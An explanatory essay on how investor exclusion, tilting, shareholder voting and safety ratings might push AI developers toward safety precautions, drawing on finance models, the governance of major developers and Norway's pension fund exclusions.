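# Investor screening and safety ratings as incentives for AI developers

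## How investors and ratings can reach an AI developer

Investor screening means choosing shares and bonds by a company's conduct as well as its expected return. Renneboog, ter Horst and Zhang (2007), in *Socially Responsible Investments*, trace it to religious limits on lending and trade. The Methodist Church in Britain avoided alcohol, tobacco, weapons and gambling when it began to buy shares in the 1920s, and the Pax World Fund opened in the United States in 1971 for savers who opposed the Vietnam War. By 2003, American managers ran more than $2 trillion in screened portfolios. A fund that states social, environmental or governance aims is called a responsible-investment fund, or an "SRI fund" in many studies.

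Some investors and campaigners want to apply the same idea to AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models. Several outside bodies publish safety ratings, which are grades or scores for a developer's safety practices, and investors could use them to decide whom to fund. These investors and campaigners hope developers will respond with corrective actions, which are steps that reduce harm to others at some cost to the firm, such as holding back a model until testers have finished with it.

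### What an investor can do

Exclusion, or negative screening, means refusing to hold the shares or debt of the firms judged worst, or of a whole industry. A pension fund might sell its holdings in every AI developer, or only in the one with the lowest safety grade. This is the oldest approach, and for a long time it was nearly the only one. Renneboog and colleagues cite a count for 2003 in which funds with negative screens held $2.0 trillion of the $2.15 trillion in American responsible investment.

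Best-in-class selection, or positive screening, means investing in the firms that score best among their peers, even if the industry causes serious harm. For example, a fund might buy shares in the three AI developers with the highest safety grades and in no others.

Tilting means holding less of a harmful industry overall while still holding the firms in it that have taken a corrective action. A tilting fund might keep AI developers below their share of the market but still own any that let outside evaluators test a model before release. This can resemble best-in-class selection, but a tilting fund sets a fixed test that every developer could pass or every developer could fail. A best-in-class fund ranks developers against one another, so it will find something to buy even if all of them are careless.

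Engagement means using ownership to change a company's conduct, through talks with management, shareholder proposals and votes. For example, an Alphabet shareholder could file a proposal asking the board to report on how Google DeepMind follows its safety framework (its published policy on severe risks from its models). Engagement and exclusion conflict, because an investor who sells shares also gives up the votes attached to them, quite possibly to someone who cares less about the company's conduct.

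### How the investor's choice could change conduct

Any of these approaches has to work through the price of capital, managers' concern for their reputation, or the legal rights of owners.

The cost of capital is the return investors require before they will fund a firm. Suppose investors expect a company to pay out $10 a share every year, indefinitely. If they require a return of 8 per cent a year, they will pay $125 a share; if they require 10 per cent, they will pay $100. At the lower price, the company has to sell 10 million shares instead of 8 million to raise $1 billion, so its existing owners give up more of the business for the same money. If enough investors shun a careless developer, the rest will want a lower price to buy the shares the others refuse, and managers will have a financial reason to reform whenever reform costs less than the discount.

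Refusing to buy a company's shares deprives it of money only when it is raising some. Most share purchases give the company nothing, since a fund that buys on the stock exchange pays whoever was selling. The flotation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included both new shares and shares sold by existing holders. Anthropic (2026) priced 980,000,000 shares at $83 each on 18 November. It issued 956,351,354 of them itself, which raised about $79.4 billion before fees. Existing holders sold the other 23,648,646 and received about $2 billion. The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at around $97.17, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic received nothing from investors who bought at $111.50. Headlines collected in finanzen.at's *Circle Your Calendars* (2026) record that the shares fell below their issue price on 24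 November, but Anthropic lost no cash when they did.

The trading price of a developer's shares affects the developer indirectly, by guiding the terms of its next share issue and setting the value of the shares it gives its staff. But to withhold money from a developer directly, an investor has to refuse to join a funding round, a new share issue or a bond issue.

Bonds deserve more attention than they usually get because they fall due, and a borrower that wants to keep the money must go back to lenders. Shortly before the listing, Marta Khomyn, who teaches finance at Adelaide University, wrote in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (CNA, 2026) that AI companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds so far that year, more than four times the previous year's pace.

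OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Ehsan described a gap between OpenAI's growth story and investors' appetite, which is a commercial complaint. Still, the 11 per cent cut in valuation is large by the standards of most screening campaigns, and in a round of this size it had little effect on ownership. If the valuations exclude the new money, OpenAI's owners gave up about 0.87 per cent of the company instead of 0.78 per cent.

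Investors' influence also depends on how soon a developer will need to raise money again. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised a further $26 billion from a private share sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC alongside the flotation. Adding the $79.4 billion from the flotation brings the total to about $237 billion, compared with $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months. Investors therefore have little financial leverage over Anthropic for now. They may have more later, since Anthropic will have to meet total commitments of about $895.4 billion from revenue or new capital.

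The cost of capital can also discourage caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter requires it to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock for that reason. If they did, Anthropic would pay more to raise capital because it had committed to caution.

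Reputation can influence a company without any money changing hands. Managers may dislike seeing their company on a list of excluded firms, or at the bottom of a published ranking, because recruits, customers and officials read such lists too. This is the only channel open to people with no investments, and it reaches private companies as easily as listed ones. Its effect is hard to measure. Renneboog and colleagues call the 1980s campaigns against companies doing business in apartheid South Africa "relatively successful", citing a 1986 California law that required the state's pension funds to sell more than $6 billion of holdings. The size of those sales doesn't show how the companies responded.

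Anthropic faced this kind of pressure in the week it went public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes an open letter against the flotation and protests in two cities. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company in September, spoke at one of the protests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised the same day that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Such a promise is easy to make at the time, but it gives critics something to hold the company to.

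Engagement depends on ownership rights. An ordinary share usually comes with a vote on directors and shareholder proposals, and some power to sue. Lenders get no vote, though they can write conditions into a loan. How much influence an investor's votes give depends on who holds the rest, and at AI developers they often give little.

### Which developers an investor can reach

Nine companies make up most of the field as of December 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral.

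Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November, so anyone can now buy or refuse them. According to The Tech Portal, the seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote either of them, even though the founders' economic stake is only about 10 per cent, by The Paypers' figures. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they also receive shares without votes. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, although their special share does eventually lapse, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Engaged shareholders can therefore argue with Anthropic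 and embarrass it, but they can't pass a proposal the founders oppose.

OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), and its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it should be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until it lists, only a small group of investors can refuse it money directly. SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and other existing backers were among those in talks over the latest round. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board.

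Public-market investors finance OpenAI through its suppliers. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, announced a $20 billion capital raise in November, about half in stock and half in debt. Oracle now says the OpenAI contract is fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. A fund that excluded OpenAI but bought the new Oracle shares would still have helped pay for OpenAI's computers.

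Other developers belong to larger companies. Investors cannot buy or sell Google DeepMind separately from Alphabet, which mostly sells advertising, so they can express a view about DeepMind's safety practices only through Alphabet. Meta's AI laboratory and Alibaba Cloud also cannot be traded separately from their parent companies. Outside shareholders have limited control over these parents. Alphabet's two founders together hold a majority of the votes, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of Alibaba's board.

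xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the newest case. Elon Musk folded it into his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026, and SpaceX, whose *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 20 May, listed on 12 June. A buyer gets rockets, satellite internet, a social network and an AI developer in one share. The money moves around inside, too. Starlink, the satellite business, makes the profits, while the AI segment took $12.7 billion of the group's $20.74 billion capital spending in 2025, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The same filing describes insider shares with ten votes each, along with provisions that could limit shareholders' influence over board elections and send some legal claims to arbitration. Musk has 85 per cent of the vote, by the count in Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

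The remaining three companies are smaller. Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so outside investors can trade its shares. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. Investors who screen companies have very little funding to withhold from a developer with that kind of backer. Mistral, a French developer, has grown through private funding rounds, including one in September 2025 led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machinery.

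The companies also own stakes in and buy from one another, which makes it harder for investors to favour one over the others. Alphabet's shareholders indirectly own part of Anthropic. Semafor reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, xAI's parent, $45 billion over three years ($1.25 billion a month) for computing capacity. A best-in-class fund that picked Anthropic and rejected xAI would therefore hold shares in one of SpaceX's larger customers.

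### Why profit alone may buy too little safety

Investor screening and safety ratings are worth the effort only if developers do not already have enough reason to be careful. Khomyn argues in CNA that they do not. She describes AI safety as a public good because each developer bears a fraction of the cost of an accident and keeps the rewards of moving fast.

Suppose a precaution costs the developer *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *p*, and the accident would do total harm *H*, of which a share *s* would fall on the developer. Society gains from the precaution if *pH* is greater than *c*, but the developer gains only if *spH* is greater than *c*. In an invented example, a delay that costs $2 billion and removes a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in harm is worth $10 billion to society. If the developer would bear a tenth of the harm, the delay is worth $1 billion to the developer,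 which is less than it costs, so the developer releases the model on time.

*s* has a ceiling for very large accidents, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of their first day of trading, so its owners could bear at most 13 per cent of a $10 trillion harm. thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds will perform identically, so the financial signal disappears in that case.

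Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, expects shareholders to push for safety once pensions and savings depend on AI companies, because catastrophic accidents, litigation and investigations can wipe out shareholder value (*Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, The Korea Times). Her argument has some support. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Customers can leave as well. X, the social network now owned by SpaceX, lost $595 million in advertising revenue in 2024 after brands left, though Semafor adds that some came back.

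In the symbols above, Zhang argues that *s* is larger than pessimists suppose, and that caution also earns some business *b* of its own, so the developer compares *spH* + *b* with *c*. This seems right for ordinary failures, since a developer whose model leaks a client's files loses the client. It makes Khomyn's claim that safety spending will lose money without mandatory standards look too strong. Zhang's argument weakens as accidents get bigger or harder to trace to one company. She also wants securities law to require audits of safety controls, modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made American companies assess their controls over financial reporting.

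Others expect a stock market listing to do harm. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whom Futurism quoted before the companies went public, thought that slowing the release of new models would become much harder once index funds and retirees owned shares in them.

Ratings can affect *b*. Customers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will not pay more for care, and a credible grade could change that without any investor being involved. Investors may bear more of *H* than the developer does. Khomyn estimates that about 44 per cent of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does, so an accident at one developer that brought down the rest would cost the fund's holders far more than their stake in that developer. On purely financial grounds, a diversified owner should therefore want more caution than a developer's founders do. But index investors do not choose among developers,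 and at Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta the founders control the vote.

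## What economic models predict about exclusion and selection

### Exclusion as a tax on capital

When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the remaining investors bear more of its risk than they would have chosen, so they pay less for the shares. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) modelled this for polluting companies in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*. The lower share price raises a polluter's cost of capital, and the polluter can avoid this by cleaning up, because green investors will then hold its shares again. With realistic inputs, no polluter in the model reformed until green investors controlled more than 20 per cent of all funds. Heinkel and colleagues estimated the actual share at 10 per cent at most.

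*Asset returns as carbon taxes* (Chittaro, Piazzesi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every investor had green preferences, the returns they required would give firms the same incentives as a carbon tax. But a small share of investors who care only about returns is enough to make the cut in emissions much smaller.

A standard model of portfolio choice gives the size of the discount. In this model, each investor prefers a higher expected return and lower variance, and *A* measures how strongly they dislike variance. An investor keeps buying a stock until its expected return minus the safe interest rate equals *A* times the covariance between the stock's return and the return on their whole portfolio. Investors therefore require a higher expected return from a stock that adds more risk to what they already own.

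Let the stock make up a share *S* of the market, with volatility *σ* and correlation *ρ* with the other stocks taken together. When everyone holds the market, each investor has *S* of their wealth in the stock. Now investors with a share *q* of all wealth refuse it. The rest have only 1 − *q* of the wealth and must hold the whole company, so the stock's weight in their portfolios rises from *S* to *S*/(1 − *q*), an increase of *S* × *q*/(1 − *q*). They can offset part of the added risk by selling other stocks to the excluders, since stocks tend to move together. This removes a fraction *ρ*² of the added variance and leaves 1 − *ρ*². The stock's required return therefore rises by

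*A* × *S* × *σ*²(1 − *ρ*²) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

For example, if *A* = 3, *S* = 2 per cent, *σ* = 35 per cent a year and *ρ* = 0.6, the factors before *q*/(1 − *q*) multiply to 3 × 0.02 × 0.1225 × 0.64, or about 47 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). (*S* would be 2 per cent for Anthropic, valued at $1.3 trillion at its first day's close, in a $65 trillion market.) If the excluders own 5 per cent of wealth, *q*/(1 − *q*) is 1/19 and the required return rises by about 2.5 basis points. If they own 30 per cent, the ratio is 3/7 and the rise is about 20 basis points.

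In the earlier example, a company that pays out $10 a share every year sells for $125 a share when investors require an 8 per cent return. If investors with 5 per cent of all wealth excluded the company, its share price would fall to $124.61, and if investors with 30 per cent did so, it would fall to $121.93. For the price to fall to $100, investors with about 81 per cent of all wealth would have to exclude it.

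Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reach a smaller number with a version of the same formula. They apply it to American companies that fail to qualify for FTSE4Good, a stock index with social and environmental standards, as a group. These companies make up 27 per cent of the market by value, and their returns have a correlation of 0.93 with those of the companies that qualify. They take the excluders' share as 2 per cent, based on the money in responsible mutual funds, and replace *A* × *σ*² with the stock market's historical premium of 6 per cent. The required return rises by 0.44 basis points, or by 10.6 basis points with the highest estimate of the excluders' share, 33 per cent.

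The correlation explains much of the gap between this estimate and the single-stock example. A quarter of the market is diversified enough to behave much like the other three quarters, so investors need almost no extra return to swap one for the other. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that excluders would need 85 per cent of the market to raise a dirty company's cost of capital by one percentage point. A single AI developer has more company-specific risk, though perhaps less than a correlation of 0.6 implies, because much of the American index already depends on AI. With *ρ* = 0.8, the 2.5 basis points in the example fall to 1.4.

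### Holding the companies that improve

Polluters in Heinkel and colleagues' model have a reason to reform because green investors will buy their shares if they do. But many policies exclude companies even if they reform. A fund that refuses to own any oil company will refuse one that builds wind farms, and a fund that refuses every AI developer treats the most careful like the most careless. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier compare this blanket exclusion with tilting in *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022).

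Their model has one harmful company. Its manager can take a corrective action that reduces the harm but lowers the company's long-run value. The company also sells new shares to pay for expansion, which adds to the harm. A large investor who wants only to reduce harm announces a policy, and the manager then decides whether to act.

Blanket exclusion limits a harmful company's expansion by keeping its share price as low as the investor can. But the investor stays away whether or not the manager reduces the harm, which Edmans and colleagues compare to paying a manager a flat salary. Tilting resembles a bonus, because the investor buys shares and raises their price if the manager reduces the harm. Its drawback is that a harmful company gets cheaper capital.

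Suppose the manager puts a weight *ω* on today's share price and 1 − *ω* on long-run value. Let *D* be the rise in the company's market value when the responsible investor holds its shares, and let *c* be what the action costs the company, net of any benefit to the company. In the simplest case, the company is not issuing shares and everyone can see the action. Then *c* reduces both the share price and the long-run value, so the manager loses *c* in full, gains *ωD*, and acts only if *ωD* exceeds *c*. Under blanket exclusion, *D* is zero, so the manager never acts.

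The release delay described earlier costs the developer $2 billion and spares it $1 billion in expected accident losses, so *c* is $1 billion. Suppose the developer is worth $1.3 trillion, and investors with 5 per cent of all wealth will hold its shares only if it delays. A change of 2.5 basis points in the required return moves the value of a company with steady payouts by about 0.3 per cent, which makes *D* about $4 billion. A manager with *ω* = 0.5 counts that as $2 billion, which is more than *c*, and delays the release, while one with *ω* = 0.2 counts it as $0.8 billion and releases on time.

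An effect on the cost of capital applies to a developer's whole value, so it can be large enough to pay for a precaution even when it is too small to change whether the developer builds a data centre. But the $4 billion figure holds only if investors with 5 per cent of all wealth apply the same test and a manager can notice a 0.3 per cent change in price. A change that small could be hard to notice among larger movements, such as the 13 per cent fall in Anthropic's shares between the open and the close of their first day.

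The size of *ω* also matters. Managers may care about today's price because a low one invites a takeover, gets them fired or hurts their reputations. Founders who control the vote face little risk of takeover or dismissal. But Edmans and colleagues show that even a manager with *ω* = 0 will respond if the company is issuing shares, since a higher price raises more money for the same number of shares. Tilting should therefore work best on developers that are about to raise equity, which for now means OpenAI more than Anthropic.

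Exclusion is still the better strategy in some cases. Tilting helps a harmful company grow, so the improvement has to outweigh the growth. Suppose harm is proportional to the company's size, and the action cuts the harm per unit of size by a fraction *ξ*. If the investor's purchases make the company 3 per cent larger, tilting reduces total harm only if *ξ* is above about 2.9 per cent. Edmans and colleagues suggest excluding makers of controversial weapons, such as cluster munitions, because these companies can do little to make their products less harmful. They suggest tilting for fossil fuels, where companies can invest in clean energy. Exclusion also compares more favourably when the action is expensive or the manager cares little about the share price, because the investor then has to buy more shares to persuade the manager to act.

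People who disagree about AI risk can therefore accept this model and still choose opposite policies. Someone who thinks testing and security would prevent most of the harm should tilt, while someone who thinks nobody knows how to make a very advanced model safe should set *ξ* close to zero and exclude every developer.

In the model, a given company is always worth less under tilting than under exclusion if its manager cares at all about the share price, because the manager gives up some long-run value to attract the investor. Yet the companies that tilting investors hold can be more valuable and less harmful than the ones they exclude, because the investors picked companies where corrective action works well. Anyone who compared the two groups in fund data might wrongly conclude that the corrective action had raised profits.

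### Safety work that investors cannot see

Tilting depends on investors knowing whether the manager has acted. For cases where the market can't see the action, Edmans and colleagues let the investor rely on a public signal, such as a rating, that is right with probability *τ*, where 1 means always right and 0.5 is a coin toss.

If the rating is right with probability *τ*, acting raises the chance of a good rating from 1 − *τ* to *τ*, so the manager's expected reward falls from *ωD* to *ωD*(2*τ* − 1). The cost also falls, to (1 − *ω*)*c*, because buyers who can't see the spending don't mark the shares down for it. With *ω* = 0.5, *c* = $1 billion and *D* = $4 billion, the developer delays its release only if the rating is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. If the rating is right 55 per cent of the time, *D* has to reach $10 billion. The investor then has to buy so much stock that the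 company's growth may do more harm than the action prevents. If the rating is right only half the time, no purchase will persuade the manager, and exclusion is the better policy.

Edmans and colleagues argue that fear of being accused of greenwashing can deter an investor from doing research to look past a poor rating. A pension fund might learn in private meetings that a developer with a low safety grade has excellent internal controls. If it buys the shares, its members see only that it bought a badly rated company. A fund that expects enough criticism will follow the rating, and so has no reason to do the research. The market, and not only the investor, therefore has to be able to observe the developer's action.

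Much of the safety work inside AI developers is hard to observe. Outsiders can read a safety framework and check whether independent evaluators tested a model before release. They usually can't tell whether staff follow the framework as a deadline approaches, how much computing power safety researchers get, or how well the company guards the files that contain a trained model. A decision not to train a dangerous model also leaves them nothing to inspect. A factory's injury record eventually reveals bad practice, but outsiders can't rely on accident records to judge AI developers, because a careless developer may go for years without a catastrophe, just like a careful one. All of this makes *τ* hard even to estimate.

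The problem gets worse if raters can see some of a developer's safety work but not the rest. Tilting then rewards the visible part, and a developer with a fixed number of safety staff can move them from research to writing the documents that raters count. This would raise its grade without making its models safer, and could make them less safe.

Ratings in other industries have a similar weakness. Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, separated what 9,130 companies in 77 countries promised (policies, targets and reports) from what they achieved (outcomes and controversies). Ratings from four large providers tracked the promises closely and the achievements only weakly. Bams and van der Kroft don't think the promises are empty, because companies that made more of them tended to perform better later, in data going back as far as 15 years. That is some comfort for slow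 problems such as emissions, but an AI developer could release many generations of models in that time.

Developers' work would be easier to observe if they gave outside evaluators more access or underwent the audits of safety controls that Zhang proposes. In the model, however, managers are unlikely to disclose everything voluntarily. Even a manager who intends to act will choose a noisy signal, disclosing just enough to keep the investor interested, because the investor must promise to buy more shares when the signal is noisy.

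### Votes and subsidies

Investors who keep their shares can vote for corrective action. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with divestment and consumer boycotts. In its model, a company can avoid harm *h* by paying a fixed cost *d*, which benefits society if *h* is greater than *d*. Each investor puts a weight *λ*, between zero and one, on other people's welfare.

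Suppose shareholders can vote on a precaution that costs $2 billion and prevents $10 billion in expected harm. If it passed, an investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $2,000, while society would gain a net $8 billion. The investor votes yes if *λ*, the weight they give to society's gain relative to their own, is greater than 2,000 divided by 8 billion, or one part in four million. So voting gives the best outcome for society if most shareholders are even slightly altruistic.

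Divestment demands far more of responsible investors than voting does. Only those with a high enough *λ* will take part, and nobody divests unless the most responsible investors are willing to bear most of the cost of the clean-up. Selfish investors also buy much of the stock that divesting investors sell. Divestment can push companies into precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. But it works better than voting when most shareholders are purely selfish, because then every responsible proposal fails.

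Van Binsbergen makes a related argument for buying shares. If 49 per cent of the votes already favour a proposal, responsible investors need to buy only a little over 1 per cent more to pass it. Buying a small stake cannot swing the vote this way at Anthropic and SpaceX, where founders control the vote.

The outcome of a vote at these companies depends mainly on the founders. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 per cent of it, so a precaution that cost the company $2 billion would cost each of them about $29 million on average. By the same arithmetic, each should support it if their *λ* is above about 0.4 per cent. That is a low threshold for people who say they founded the company to make AI safe, so selfishness would be a poor explanation if they rejected the precaution. More likely, they would think that the harm is smaller than critics claim, or that a rival would cause it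 anyway. Outside shareholders could still try to persuade them otherwise.

An investor could also pay for the safer choice directly. Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, model an entrepreneur who needs outside money and can choose dirty or clean production. Dirty production earns more but is worse for society, and investors who care only about profit will fund either. They then add a responsible fund to the model and find that its effect depends on its instructions.

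A fund that cares only about harm done by companies in its portfolio will buy companies that are already clean. It gives up no return and changes nothing, since those companies would have been clean without it. This is a serious problem for best-in-class selection, because a fund that buys the three AI developers with the highest grades can report a high average grade without having made any developer safer.

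A fund has an effect only if it also counts the harm that a company would have done without the fund's money. It will then accept a lower return to make clean production worthwhile. Oehmke and Opp rank investments by the benefit per dollar of responsible capital, including the harm avoided, so a very dirty company can be a better investment than a clean one. The fund could buy a special bond at a high price while ordinary investors buy a normal bond, or pay extra for a class of shares that controls the choice of technology.

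The fund might offer an AI developer a ten-year loan of $20 billion on condition that outside evaluators test every model before release. If the condition costs the developer $1 billion overall and other lenders charge 8 per cent a year, the fund would have to set its rate about 0.75 percentage points lower to compensate. That is far more than the few basis points that exclusion is likely to add to a developer's cost of capital, but the fund could write the condition into the contract. It would also need savers willing to accept lower returns for a benefit that everyone shares. Oehmke and Opp suggest state-owned funds as one solution.

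Their other recommendation, to fund the growth of clean companies that are short of money, applies less well to AI because it assumes that more clean production is good for society. Many people who worry about AI would dispute that more frontier models, even from the most careful developer, are good for society. Funding outside evaluators or safety research avoids this dispute.

### Where AI developers differ from the companies in the models

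Berk and van Binsbergen get such a small effect partly because they assume that all investors who don't exclude a stock are willing to buy it. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, drop that assumption. Index funds hold each stock at its market weight and don't buy extra shares when green investors sell, so the remaining active investors have to buy them all. When green investors were numerous and active ones scarce, excluding the most polluting companies raised their cost of capital by 18 to 24 basis points. With green investors at 30 per cent of the market, the rise was 41 to 49 basis points.

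The effect in the simple formula changes in the same direction, because the 1 − *q* in the denominator becomes the share of wealth that active investors own. If excluders own 5 per cent of wealth and index funds own 90 per cent of the rest, active investors own the remaining 9.5 per cent, and the effect in the worked example rises from 2.5 basis points to about 25. Index funds make screening considerably more powerful, but an effect of 25 basis points would still lower the $125 share price only to about $121.

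Cheng and colleagues also find that exclusion has a larger effect when the excluded companies share a risk. If climate policy could hurt all heavy polluters at once, active investors who buy their stocks risk losing money on all of them together, and in the most severe case the companies' cost of capital rises by 93 to 136 basis points. AI developers also share risks, such as a slump in demand for AI or a strict new law. These shared risks would strengthen the effect of excluding every developer more than the effect of excluding only the worst, but excluding every developer gives none of them a reason to improve.

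Professional traders counteract exclusion by buying the shares that excluders have made cheap. Edmans and colleagues find that such a trader weakens both exclusion and selection, but weakens exclusion more because exclusion leaves more shares for the trader to buy.

Private companies have fewer investors to choose from. Oehmke and Opp describe an earlier model by Augustin Landier and Stefano Lovo in which companies have to search for funding, so losing some investors hurts them even if the price of risk stays the same. This model fits OpenAI's private funding rounds better than it fits a stock exchange, since few investors can supply billions of dollars at a time. *Socially Responsible Finance* (Landier and Lovo, 2025) adds an indirect route, in which a responsible fund invests in clean companies and makes them buy from cleaner suppliers. Similarly, a fund that owned banks and hospitals could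 ask them to use only AI developers that allow outside testing. This would put pressure on DeepSeek or Mistral without the fund having to own their shares.

The models also leave out rivalry between companies. Edmans and colleagues study a single company, and Broccardo and colleagues deliberately ignore how one company's conduct affects another. With nine leading developers, a delay at one may send customers to a less careful rival. If the $2 billion delay removes a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion accident at one developer but adds a 0.6 per cent chance at another, society's gain before costs falls from $10 billion to $4 billion. Rivalry can also help, because customers who leave a careless developer short of capital may go to a more careful one. In either case, investors who apply the same condition to all the developers avoid giving an advantage to any that refuse to comply.

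Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows how much harm a company does, and Oehmke and Opp assume that investors can see which technology a company uses and write that into a contract. Neither assumption holds for AI. Experts disagree about the size of the risk and about which actions are corrective. Some regard publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a safety measure because outsiders can then study the model. Others regard it as reckless because published weights can't be recalled. If half of the responsible investors reward publication and the other half punish it, *D* is roughly zero. A widely trusted safety rating could get investors to apply the same test, but any mistake in the rating would then distort every developer's incentives.

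## What happened to firms that large investors excluded

### How the Norwegian fund excludes a company

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, worth about $2.3 trillion, invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad. For two decades it has published the names of companies it refuses to invest in and its reasons. Most investors don't publish such lists, so much of the evidence on how exclusion affects companies comes from this fund.

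Until November 2025, a five-member Council on Ethics advised the fund on which companies to exclude. The guidelines ruled out some products, including tobacco, coal and certain weapons, and some conduct, including serious human rights abuses, severe environmental damage and corruption. The product rules left little room for judgement, but conduct cases needed an investigation. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* describes how its staff of nine searched news services and databases and picked out the companies most likely to go on causing serious harm. The staff wrote to each of these companies with questions and sent it a draft of any recommendation for comment. The council sent its final recommendation to Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund. If the bank agreed, it sold the shares before announcing the exclusion.

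Few of the companies the Council assessed ended up on the list. In 2025 it assessed 363 and issued recommendations on 19, and the bank excluded ten. At the end of that year, 115 companies were on the list on the Council's recommendation, and the bank had added another 65 by itself because of coal. The fund held shares in about 7,200 other companies.

The Council reviewed the list of excluded companies every year and recommended readmitting a company if the reason for its exclusion no longer applied. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice in that period and readmitted 20. The Council also found that companies didn't necessarily carry out their written policies, so it began asking for action plans, risk assessments and whistleblowing reports. An investor assessing an AI developer's safety framework would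 have good reason to ask for similar evidence.

### What exclusion did to share prices

In *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions*, Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) studied the 189 companies that the fund excluded between 2005 and 2021. They built a hypothetical portfolio, adding each company the month after its exclusion and dropping it on readmission. They compared the portfolio's return with what a standard model predicts for stocks with similar risks. The excess return, known as alpha, was 5.2 per cent a year with companies weighted equally and 6.9 per cent with companies weighted by size. Companies that the fund later readmitted had an alpha of 5.6 per cent while excluded and roughly zero after readmission.

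This could mean that exclusion is extremely expensive for companies. If shareholders demand an extra 5 percentage points of return a year, the company's cost of capital rises by 500 basis points, while most of the models predict a rise of between a few and a few dozen. But a 500-point rise would cut the share price in the earlier example from $125 to about $77.

Berle and colleagues found no lasting fall in the share prices of excluded companies. The fund owned 1.5 per cent of a typical company and usually had about two months to sell, but prices drifted upwards during that time. They dipped when the fund announced the exclusion, and within a week the dip was no longer statistically significant. The companies also seem to have had a similar alpha in the two years before exclusion, although that estimate is too noisy to be strong evidence. Berle and colleagues report no evidence that the fund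 caused the high returns. The Council worked mostly from public information, so other investors probably learned little from its verdict.

However, their study could not have detected an effect as small as the models predict. If investors with 1.5 per cent of all wealth shun a company like the one in the earlier example, its required return rises by less than one basis point and its share price falls by about 0.1 per cent, which ordinary daily trading would hide. The results are good evidence against a large effect from one very big fund acting alone, but they don't show what would happen if a third of all investors joined it.

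### How many companies reformed

Of the 189 companies, 26 (14 per cent) got back in. If exclusion cost a company 5 percentage points a year, more would probably have tried. Reform may have been even more expensive for most of them, but a simpler explanation is that managers didn't think exclusion was costing them much.

Some of the 14 per cent of excluded companies that changed would have done so anyway, so 14 per cent is not the success rate of exclusion, and 86 per cent is not its failure rate. To measure the effect of exclusion, we would need to know how many similar companies made the same changes without being excluded. Exclusion had no effect if 14 per cent of them did, but it nearly tripled the rate of reform if only 5 per cent did.

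Several readmissions had other plausible causes. Rio Tinto returned in 2019 after selling its interest in the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, whose government had been pressing for local ownership. Atal, a Polish company that had employed North Korean labourers, returned after Poland confirmed that all such workers had left the country. Dongfeng, a Chinese vehicle maker that had supplied Myanmar's military, took no action and returned because sanctions on Myanmar ended. A company can also return without reducing any harm, by selling the operation involved. IJM, which had been converting tropical forest into oil palm plantations, sold the plantations, and the mining at Grasberg continued after Rio Tinto left.

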